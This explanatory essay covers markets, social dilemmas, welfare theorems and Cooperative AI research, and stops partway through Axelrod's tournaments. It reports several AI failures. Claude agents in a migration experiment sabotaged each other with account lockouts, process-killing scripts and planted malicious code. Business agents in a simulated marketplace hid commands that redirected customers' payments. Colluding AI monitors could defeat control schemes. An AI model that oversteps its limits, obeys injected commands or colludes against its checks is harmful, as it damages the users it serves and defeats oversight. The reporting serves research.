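# Can Competition Among Self-Interested Agents Produce a Good Outcome for Everyone? Markets, Social Dilemmas and Cooperative AI

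## The question and the terms it needs

Economists, philosophers and game theorists have long studied what happens when many parties pursue their own ends and nobody directs them. Adam Smith's invisible hand is a symbol of the optimistic view, and overfishing is a symbol of the pessimistic one. Since about 2020, a branch of AI research has studied the same problem, because software now trades, negotiates and writes code alongside software that serves someone else.

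Whether the result is good for everyone depends on who "everyone" is. On the narrowest reading, it means the competitors, and the result is good if they end up as well off as they could have been. A wider reading adds people who do not compete but live with the outcome, such as customers and neighbours. The widest is the *impartial good*, the value of an outcome counting everyone it affects, wherever and whenever they live, whether or not they took part. That includes people born centuries from now and anyone who may someday live on other planets. A town with two sellers shows how the same contest can come out well on one reading and badly on another.

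### Two sellers and one table

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions to advance a goal, such as a person, a firm, a program or an AI model. Its *utility*, or payoff, is a number that measures how well an outcome serves that goal.

Two lamp makers are the only ones in their town. Each sets a price once, without knowing what the other will do. If both keep their prices high, each earns 2. If both cut, each earns 1. If only one cuts, that seller takes nearly all the customers and earns 3, while the other earns 0. Game theorists say that a seller who keeps the price high *cooperates* and one who cuts it *defects*. Defecting means benefiting oneself at the expense of the group, which here includes only the two sellers.

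| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Switching from cooperating to defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and takes 2 from the other's, so when both switch, each ends up with 1 less.

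Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. If *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s utility, *s*ᵢ\* its strategy and *s*₋ᵢ\* the other agents' strategies, then the starred strategies form an equilibrium when *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*) for every agent *i* and every alternative *s*ᵢ. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a seller who switches to defection goes from 2 to 3. Under mutual defection, a seller who switches drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to change. An equilibrium is a prediction of how self-interested agents will behave, and the outcome can be bad for all of them, as it is here, where each seller gets 1 instead of the 2 that mutual cooperation would give.

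Economists judge such outcomes using the *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and of the four outcomes in the table, only mutual defection is not efficient. The lopsided result of 3 and 0 is efficient because every other cell gives the winner less than 3. Efficiency is therefore a weak standard. Its attraction is that it doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, but for the same reason it ranks 2 and 2 no higher than 3 and 0.

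A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example, and the exact values of its four payoffs do not matter as long as their order stays the same.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that players in the lamp makers' position already know everything relevant, so neither deeper understanding nor more talk changes their incentives. B can promise to keep the price up and still do better by breaking the promise. A *commitment*, a binding, believable undertaking to act in a certain way under stated conditions, does help. Suppose A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The condition is essential because if A bound itself to cooperate whatever B did,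 B would defect and get 3. A *mechanism* is a rule or institution that changes agents' incentives, such as a contract or a mediator.

### The people outside the table

So far, the two sellers seem to have made themselves worse off by each acting sensibly. But suppose that when both cut prices, the buyers gain 4 units between them, because they pay less for lamps they would have bought anyway and some who went without now own one. Suppose also that the extra lamps end up in a pit outside the town and that, eighty years later, lead from the pit reaches a well and the people who drink from it lose 5 units.

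The price war is then bad for the sellers, whose joint earnings fall from 4 to 2, but good for the buyers. It is bad when everyone affected is counted, because the sellers' 2 plus the buyers' 4 minus the 5 units of harm from the lead leaves a total of 1, compared with 4 if the sellers had cooperated. If the lead had done only 1 unit of harm, the total would have been 5 and the price war would have been good overall, with the sellers' and buyers' results unchanged.

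The poisoned well is an *externality*, an effect of a choice on someone who had no say in it and whose gain or loss is not reflected in the price. The buyers' gain is not an externality, because it reaches them through the price.

Adding up units across people like this is an assumption that philosophers dispute. Impartiality determines whose gains and losses count, but not how to combine them. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off could count the same people and still rank the two outcomes the other way.

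In this town "cooperation" is a price-fixing ring. This is usually called *collusion*, in which agents who ought to be competing cooperate in a way that harms others. Dafoe and colleagues list other kinds of cooperation that productive societies forbid, such as students sharing answers in an examination and journal reviewers soliciting payment from authors. Rivalry also depends on a good deal of cooperation. The lamp makers can compete on price because they use the same currency, the same courts enforce their contracts, and neither destroys the other's workshop. Dafoe and colleagues also think that competition between groups has been among the greatest drivers of cooperation within them. So a general verdict on competition or cooperation is not worth much until we know which institutions and rules the rivals share, and whether an agreement between partners harms anyone else.

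### Cooperative AI as a research field

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is the founding statement of *Cooperative AI*, the research field that studies how AI systems can help people, machines or both solve cooperation problems. Most of the paper's authors worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The paper proposes building agents with the skills needed to cooperate, building tools that help whole populations cooperate, and using AI research to learn about cooperation generally. The skills are understanding other agents, communicating with them and making commitments. Institutions, from informal norms to legal systems, would provide whatever else cooperation needs.

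Dafoe and colleagues argued, in part, that AI research had focused on the wrong games. Its celebrated successes came in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Using keywords as a rough guide, they found that around 10 to 15 per cent of machine learning papers' citations on multi-agent topics were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers.

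They believe pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. But counting possible games is weak evidence of how often each kind occurs in life. Their supporting arguments are stronger. Adding a third player typically gives some pair a chance to gain together, and players can also gain together when one is able to help another at some sacrifice. In most situations of interest, including the lamp makers', the players have *mixed motives*, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly clash.

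In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors presented the argument to general scientific readers in a *Nature* comment, *Cooperative AI*. They said cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The comment also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that started with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research.

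In 2020 the stated aim of cooperative AI was to help agents "find ways to improve their joint welfare", meaning the welfare of those who cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a broader aim. It supports research "for the benefit of all" and warns that progress in the field may not benefit everyone. An agent can use its understanding of others to deceive them as well as to cooperate, and the ability to make binding promises also lets it make binding threats. The Foundation therefore wants to fund work that advances cooperative skills faster than skills of manipulation and coercion.

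Dafoe and colleagues also saw this difficulty, and answered with the hypothesis that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They argue first that cooperators gain directly, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. They also argue that when everyone gets better at coercion, the improvements largely cancel, as they do when two chess players both train. Finally, they argue that larger and more inclusive groups seem to have fared better historically than small parasitic ones.

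The lamp makers are a counterexample to the first argument taken alone. By acting together they gain 2, and the buyers forgo 4. If anything saves the hypothesis, it is the phrase "broadly distributed", since buyers with the same skills could also organise and bargain the price down. But people living eighty years from now cannot organise with anyone today. The authors say the argument's strength depends on social context and leave the question open.

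### Three ways for a group of AI agents to fail

The Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which has more than forty authors, gives the fullest account of what can go wrong. It distinguishes three failures.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, so that one yielded to the right for an ambulance and the other to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect this problem to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other.

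In their work, *conflict* means any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that is not Pareto efficient for the agents involved. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, since it includes mutual defection in the table above as well as war.

*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that the rest of us do not want. The standard worry is pricing software that learns to keep prices high. Collusion is also a concern in AI safety, because several schemes for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and they stop working if the two systems cooperate. Conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI systems become more capable, because they arise from what the agents want, and more capable agents are better at getting it.

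The classification depends on whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, which the payoffs alone do not determine. A price war between lamp sellers is conflict if one wants the sellers to cooperate and healthy competition if one wants cheap lamps. Hammond and colleagues begin by separating settings on this basis.

### Aligned agents, opposed users

Much AI safety research concerns *alignment*, which Hammond and colleagues define as ensuring that an AI system acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, because there is a clear principal on top, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, because several principals have a claim. The table shows why solving alignment does not solve cooperation.

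If each lamp maker hands pricing over to a perfectly aligned AI agent, the payoffs stay the same, because each agent has exactly the same goals as its owner. Both agents therefore defect, and each owner gets 1. Hammond and colleagues give an example closer to daily life, in which an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. Each assistant would serve its user well, but if everyone had one, nobody could get a table.

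The argument requires owners whose interests diverge. If A gives B's payoff a weight of *w* relative to A's own, defecting changes A's utility by 1 − 2*w*, so an agent aligned with A will cooperate once *w* exceeds one half. Some writers also use "alignment" in a stronger sense, which requires an AI system to do what is actually good rather than simply what its customer wants. If every system served the same impartial good, conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense could not arise between them, though miscoordination still could.

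A more hopeful reply is that capable agents may find solutions that their owners would miss. Hammond and colleagues grant that AI systems could search a larger space of possible deals, monitor agreements and act as mediators. But they doubt this will happen by default, since the selfish motives behind a conflict are also motives to use AI to win it.

There is now some evidence of how *language-model agents*, AI systems that are built on a large language model and take actions, behave when their instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model were each told to move the same program from Python to a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. All the models in the test soon assumed they were being deliberately obstructed and turned to sabotage. They disabled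 each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Greater capability did not reliably prevent conflict, though, as Anthropic found that its strongest models often locked the others out before making peace.

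Only part of this damage supports the point about alignment. Almost no one who asks for a software migration wants malware, so the agents were also doing things their users would not have approved. The conflict over the new language would have remained even if all three agents had behaved well, because one program cannot satisfy all three instructions.

By June 2026 this line of thought had funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited research on large populations of agents deployed by many different parties, because the Foundation considered work on individual models insufficient. It expected market forces to solve some of the problems and others to "fall through the gaps".

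## Trade in a competitive market

The best-known case for self-interest concerns trade. Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician in London, made it as a provocation in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714). In the poem that opens the book, a hive of vain and greedy bees prospers until the bees turn honest. They then stop buying luxuries, and many of them lose their livelihoods. Mandeville thought vice could make a society prosper only with the help of "the dextrous management of a skilful politician".

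In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that a merchant who keeps his capital at home because it is safer there also supports his own country's industry. Smith wrote that an invisible hand leads the merchant "to promote an end which was no part of his intention", though he claimed only that this happens frequently. The economist Joseph Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, points out that Smith used the phrase only once in the book, and that the argument there depends on merchants' fear of risking money abroad, which economists would now call a market imperfection. The gain also goes only to the merchant's own country, since the capital stays there. Smith knew that merchants conspire to raise prices, and he wanted the state to provide courts and public works. He never claimed that trade achieves every possible improvement. Economists took more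 than a century to define that idea, and longer to prove when it holds.

### Two traders at one price

Suppose A and B own different amounts of two goods, x and y, such as bread and wine. Each has a utility equal to the square root of x times y, so both like a balanced bundle and neither has any use for one good without the other. A starts with 8 units of x and 6 of y, written (8, 6), and B starts with (0, 2). A's utility is about 6.93 and B's is 0.

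Suppose one unit of x costs one unit of y. A's goods are then worth 14 and B's are worth 2. People with this utility function always spend half their wealth on each good, so A wants (7, 7) and B wants (1, 1). Both get what they want if A gives B one unit of x for one unit of y. No other price would work, because at a price of *p* units of y for each x, the two together want (8*p* + 8)/(2*p*) units of x, which equals the 8 units available only if *p* is 1.

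A's utility rises to 7 and B's to 1. The result is also efficient, because however A and B divide the 8 units of each good, their utilities cannot add up to more than 8, which is their total now. Neither can gain more unless the other loses.

The outcome is unequal, and nothing in the process makes it more equal. A ends up with seven times as much as B because A's goods were worth seven times as much at the start.

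### The two welfare theorems

The example illustrates the *first welfare theorem*, which states that, under certain conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices at which everyone buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and supply equals demand for every good. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put the theorem into its modern form in the 1950s.

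To prove this, suppose that some other division of the same goods would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who is better off must hold a bundle they could not have afforded at the market prices, or they would have bought it. Everyone else must hold a bundle that costs at least as much as they had to spend. If it cost less, they could have bought it, spent the change on something extra and done better than they did. So the new bundles together cost more than all the goods in the economy, which is a contradiction because they consist of those same goods.

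Let *p* be the prices, *ω*ᵢ the goods person *i* starts with and *z*ᵢ the bundle that person would get under the new division. The argument gives Σ *p*·*z*ᵢ > Σ *p*·*ω*ᵢ, which is impossible because both divisions use the same goods, so Σ *z*ᵢ = Σ *ω*ᵢ. In the example, raising B's utility to 1.5 takes goods worth at least 3 and keeping A's at 7 takes goods worth 14, for a total of at least 17, but all the goods together are worth only 16. If firms also produce goods, the proof must also show that changing production can't make the new division possible. It can't, because firms that maximise profit have already chosen the production plan worth most at the market prices, so no other plan would produce goods worth enough.

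Each condition of the theorem supports a step of this argument. People have to know what they are buying and choose what they prefer. They have to take prices as given, or what they could afford would not be fixed. They must always want a little more of something, or they would not spend the money they had left over. They must buy for themselves everything that affects their utility. This excludes externalities and requires a market for every good, including insurance against every risk and delivery at every future date.

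The last condition is needed because the proof adds up the value of everything in the economy, so that total must be finite. It can fail in an economy with an endless line of generations, where each generation has two loaves of bread in youth and none in old age, and bread does not keep. Everyone would rather eat one loaf at each age, but the old have nothing to offer the young, so no trade takes place. If every generation gave one loaf to its elders, everyone would be better off, and every giver would be repaid in old age because there is no last generation. The market outcome is therefore not Pareto efficient, even though there are no externalities and no monopolist.

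The theorem applies to markets already in equilibrium and does not explain how they get there. *Efficient allocations in double auction markets* (Pennanen, 2020) models traders in repeated double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit prices. Trading stops exactly when the goods are efficiently divided, and the repeated auctions approach a division that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. The result assumes that traders bid what the goods are worth to them and do not adjust their bids to get a better price.

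The *second welfare theorem* addresses inequality. Under somewhat stricter conditions, which rule out economies of scale among other things, markets can reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributes what people own. If the government takes 6 units of x from A and gives them to B, A has (2, 6) and B has (6, 2), and trade at a price of 1 brings both to (4, 4). Stiglitz describes this result as attractive because it separates efficiency from fairness, so people who dislike the distribution of wealth can change what people own at the start and still keep markets.

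This redistribution is difficult because the tax must not depend on anything the taxpayer can change, or people will change it to pay less. A tax on earnings discourages earning, and a government rarely knows enough about people to tax anything more fundamental. The transfer also lowers A's utility from 7 to 4, so A has no selfish reason to agree to it. Self-interest is therefore enough for the first theorem's result under its conditions, but the second theorem's result also requires someone willing and able to redistribute.

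### Where the result breaks

With only two traders, the assumption that both take the price as given is not very realistic. A owns all the x and can refuse to sell it for less than 4 units of y per unit. B then gives up one unit of y for a quarter of a unit of x, and ends with a utility of 0.5 instead of 1. A ends with (7.75, 7) and a utility of about 7.37, so A gains from the higher price. But the two utilities now add up to about 7.87, and both traders would prefer a division in which A has (7.4, 7.4) and B has (0.6, 0.6). A's ability to raise the price is called *market power*, and a group of sellers who keep prices high together can have the same effect.

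Markets fail with *public goods* for a different reason. A street lamp serves everyone who walks past, whether or not they helped pay for it. If the lamp costs 3 and is worth 2 to each of two neighbours, neither will buy it alone, though together they value it at 4.

A trade has an externality when it affects someone who takes no part in it. Suppose that C lives beside the road between A and B and owns nothing. C's utility is 3 when the road is quiet and 1 when A and B use it to exchange their goods. The price is still 1 and the trade goes ahead, because C has nothing to bid with. The trade changes the utilities of A, B and C from about 6.93, 0 and 3 to 7, 1 and 1, so the total falls from about 9.93 to 9.

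The new outcome is Pareto efficient even when C is counted. Keeping A at 7 and B at 1 requires every unit of both goods and the journey, so nothing can help C without hurting A or B. If C were rich, the outcome would be inefficient, because C could pay A and B to stay at home and all three would prefer that. C's poverty therefore makes the outcome efficient without reducing the harm. So proving that an outcome is efficient, even when everyone is counted, is not enough to show that it is impartially good.

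People not yet born are in C's position. They own nothing now and cannot outbid anyone for a forest or a stable climate. Markets give them some weight indirectly, since the owner of a forest can sell it to someone who expects to resell it, so the eventual demand for timber raises the forest's price today. But this works only for things that have owners, and interest shrinks the effect. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit worth $1,000 to someone a century from now adds less than $8 to what a buyer will pay today.

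Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, argued that market failures like these are typical. Economists usually ignore effects that reach people through prices, because when a price rises a little, sellers gain what buyers lose. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that these gains and losses don't cancel out when information is imperfect or people cannot insure against some risks, conditions they thought held in practically every economy. Some tax or subsidy could then almost always make everyone better off, even if the government knows no more than the traders do.

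One of their examples is drivers who drink. Insurance covers part of the cost of an accident, so drivers take too little care, and a tax on alcohol reduces accidents. A small tax is always beneficial in this example, and the government should raise it until the pleasure lost from a further increase equals the saving from fewer accidents. In his later lecture, Stiglitz used alcohol to argue for a subsidy. Employers who cannot tell good workers from bad pay them all according to the average, so if drink keeps the less able away from work, cheaper alcohol raises the average and employers gain more than the subsidy costs. The two examples are consistent, but they show that a government needs to know a lot to tell whether it should tax or subsidise.

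Critics doubted that these inefficiencies are large. Stiglitz conceded that nobody knows, but noted that in some models a tiny cost of searching for a better offer is enough to produce monopoly prices. Others objected that private firms could do anything a government could. Stiglitz answered that if an insurer tried to charge its customers extra for cigarettes, they would buy them elsewhere, whereas a government can tax every packet. His theorem with Greenwald shows that a helpful intervention exists, but not that real governments would choose it.

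### Bargaining over the harm

Ronald Coase gave the most influential defence of private solutions in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that if an activity harms someone, the two sides can bargain over it. One of his cases concerned a London confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose the machinery earns the confectioner 10 and costs the doctor 15. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the machinery stops, because the 10 it earns is not enough to buy the doctor's consent. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor pays between 10 and 15 to stop it. The machinery stops in both cases, which is the efficient result, though the law affects who pays.

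Coase's argument requires bargaining to cost little, and he stressed that in practice it often costs a great deal. It also requires both sides to have something to offer. If A and B may use the road freely, C, who has no property, cannot pay them to stay at home. If C has a right to a quiet road, A and B must compensate C for a loss of 2. Their joint gain is only 1.07, so they stay at home, at least if goods are worth as much to C as to them. When one side has no property, then, the law determines what happens as well as who pays.

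Bargaining can fail even when two people have clear rights and can talk for free. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller and a buyer who each privately know what an object is worth to them. The ranges of their possible values overlap, so neither knows in advance whether the buyer values it more than the seller does. They proved that no mechanism can meet four conditions at once: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, both sides do best by being honest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider has to put in money.

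The cause is that traders must be paid to be honest. A buyer who would pay $60 can gain by pretending that $50 is the limit, and will tell the truth only if it pays at least as well. The same goes for the seller. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. For both to be honest while every worthwhile sale goes through, each must receive, on average, the entire gain from trade. Together they would receive twice what the trade creates, so an outsider would have to supply the other half, an average of about $16.67 per pair of traders.

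Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism in this case completes a sale only when the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. A simple game achieves this result. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller who values the object at $50 asks for $58.33 and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they miss a deal that would have benefited both. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail in this way, but these sales would have produced the smallest gains, so the traders lose only about 16 per cent of the total possible gains.

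*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best mechanism secures at least half of the possible gains from trade on average, whatever the probability distributions of the buyer's and seller's values, as long as the two values are independent. In some cases it secures barely more than half, so no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had placed the guarantee between 32 and 74 per cent.

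The impossibility result depends on assuming that an extra dollar matters equally to people however much they already have, as Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*. If traders dislike risk enough, or if their wealth strongly affects what they will pay, fully efficient trade becomes possible. The paper also lists results, starting with Robert Wilson's in 1985, showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because each trader then has little influence on the price and little to gain by misstating what the good is worth to them.

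Ordinary markets come closer to the theorem as more people take part, but larger numbers have the opposite effect on public goods such as clean air. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite found in 1990 that private information does more damage as the group grows, because each person's honesty has less effect on whether the group gets the good, and everyone prefers to let others pay. This is a problem for Coase's reply, because it means that a bargain over pollution is harder to reach when many people are involved.

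### Markets in the laboratory

Real traders do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, so it was unclear whether real markets would come close to its prediction. Vernon Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, ran trading sessions in classrooms. Each buyer got a card with the highest price they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller got a card with the lowest price they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Traders called out offers for five to ten minutes, and anyone could accept. Then a new round began with the same cards.

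The first test had eleven buyers and eleven sellers. Supply and demand predicted a price of $2.00 and six sales. Over five rounds the average price was $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03, and the fifth round had exactly six sales. Most of the other tests gave similar results, though in one the price was still $3.32 after four rounds when theory predicted $3.10. Vernon Smith concluded that a market does not need an indefinitely large number of traders to behave competitively. A few dozen people were enough, even though they knew only their own cards and the offers they heard.

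Later experimenters looked for conditions under which prices fail to reach the competitive level. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports markets in which the competitive price would have split the gains very unequally. Prices still reached that level when traders were told everyone's values and costs, but consistently failed to reach it when some traders were given market power.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested whether such results depend on self-interest by replacing the people with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs had no aims and learned nothing. The only restriction was that a program could not buy above its value or sell below its cost. With that rule, the markets captured close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did.

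According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), this happens partly because the range of trades open to the programs narrows as a round goes on. The auction also favours traders who stand to gain most from a deal. Buyers who value the good highly make higher random bids on average, so they tend to find a seller early, while sellers with very high costs seldom find anyone to accept their offers. The mistakes that remain mostly involve traders who had little to gain.

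The rule against losses builds in some self-interest, so the experiment does not remove motives entirely. But it is evidence that much of the market's efficiency comes from the trading rules rather than the traders. Efficiency measures the total gains from trade, not how they are divided. The random programs achieved nearly the same total as people, but *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that they did worse on *profit dispersion*, meaning that individual profits strayed further from what they would be at the competitive price. In all these experiments, the total also covered only buyers and sellers, because no participant was in C's position.

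### AI agents as traders

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which language-model agents traded real belongings on people's behalf. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told a Claude model, in a short interview, what they wanted to sell and buy. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. In all, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

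That market used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The company also ran three unofficial versions. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent, based on the same items across all the runs. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference.

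Participants did not notice the gap between Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the deals Opus made for them 4.05 and those Haiku made 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

A lower price for the bicycle gives the buyer what the seller loses, so it is not inefficient, but it means that the agents' skill, along with people's starting wealth, determined who got what. The Haiku users also completed about two fewer deals each, and some of the missed deals may have benefited both sides. Competition would normally correct such a gap because dissatisfied customers would switch to a better agent, but people who rate a bad deal as fair have no reason to switch. The evidence comes from volunteers at one company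 bargaining with colleagues over small sums, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Anthropic notes that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial.

In a harsher test, *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for one of the proposals. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer who got everything requested received a benefit worth twice the average price of the order, minus the price paid. A customer who got only part of it received no benefit but still paid. The researchers added up these results to measure consumer welfare, which excludes the businesses' profits.

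When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, though still better than a customer who chose the cheapest place with the right menu. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. More choice hurt these agents because most of them contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw, and tended to take an early offer. It cannot hurt a buyer who picks the best affordable bundle, as the welfare theorem assumes.

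The researchers also had some businesses cheat by inventing awards, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants or hiding commands to the customers' agents in their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden commands often sent every payment to the cheating business.

All the models in the test strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But as long as customers' agents behave like this, a restaurant gains more by answering faster than by lowering its prices or improving its food, so competition among restaurants does little for diners.

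## The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The two lamp makers set their prices only once, so neither had to worry about how the other would react. Most sellers set prices again the next week. Cooperation can then be worthwhile even for a seller who cares only about profit, because a price cut today may lead the other seller to stop cooperating later.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose the lamp makers choose a price every week, and each follows *grim trigger*, the strategy of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. The weekly payoffs are still 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The *discount factor*, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the next round counts, or how likely it is to happen. If there is a 10 per cent chance each week that the market closes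 for good, δ is 0.9.

A seller who keeps cooperating gets 2 every week, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). A seller who defects gets 3 this week and 1 in every later week, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12. When δ is 0.25, cooperating is worth 2.67 and defecting 3.33, so the sellers end up in the price war again.

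In general, δ must be at least the immediate gain from defecting (here 3 − 2) divided by the gap between the temptation and the punishment (here 3 − 1). Players must therefore be more patient when the temptation is bigger, and can be less patient when the punishment is harsher.

Once both sellers expect permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so the threat is believable. But both would gain by agreeing to start over, and if they expect to do that, the threat deters them much less. Grim trigger also requires each seller to see what the other did, which secret discounts would prevent.

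The argument fails if both sellers know which week will be the last. Suppose the market closes after ten weeks. In week ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since they will defect in week ten whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in week nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so they defect from the start. This is called *backward induction*, and it depends on each seller being certain that the other will reason this way to the end. David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the other player can restore cooperation for most of a long game. If A thinks B might be someone who always returns cooperation, B gains by acting like such a person until near the end.

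### Many stable outcomes

The *folk theorem* generalises this result. The sellers can reach many pairs of average payoffs by mixing the four outcomes in the table, and either seller can secure 1 by always defecting. For any such pair that gives both sellers more than 1, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages if δ is close enough to 1. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

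Mutual cooperation passes this test, but so do many unfair arrangements. Suppose both sellers keep prices high for two weeks, only A cuts its price in the third, and the pattern then repeats. A averages 2.33 and B averages 1.33. If any departure from the pattern leads to permanent price cutting, B does better by keeping to the pattern as long as δ is at least about 0.83. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium no matter how patient the sellers are, because cooperating with someone who always defects brings 0 instead of 1.

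The folk theorem shows that a good outcome can be stable, but it doesn't predict which equilibrium the sellers will reach. Greater patience makes more equilibria possible, both good and bad. The theorem also covers only the players' payoffs. In the lamp makers' town, the best equilibrium for the sellers is *tacit collusion*, in which they keep prices high without ever agreeing to, and the buyers forgo 4 units every week.

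### Axelrod's tournaments

Since theory allows so many outcomes, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran an experiment in 1979, inviting researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it. He presented the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) as a "primer" on playing well. There were 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

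The winner was *tit for tat*, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first. Each averaged at least 472 points, while the best of the other programs averaged 401.

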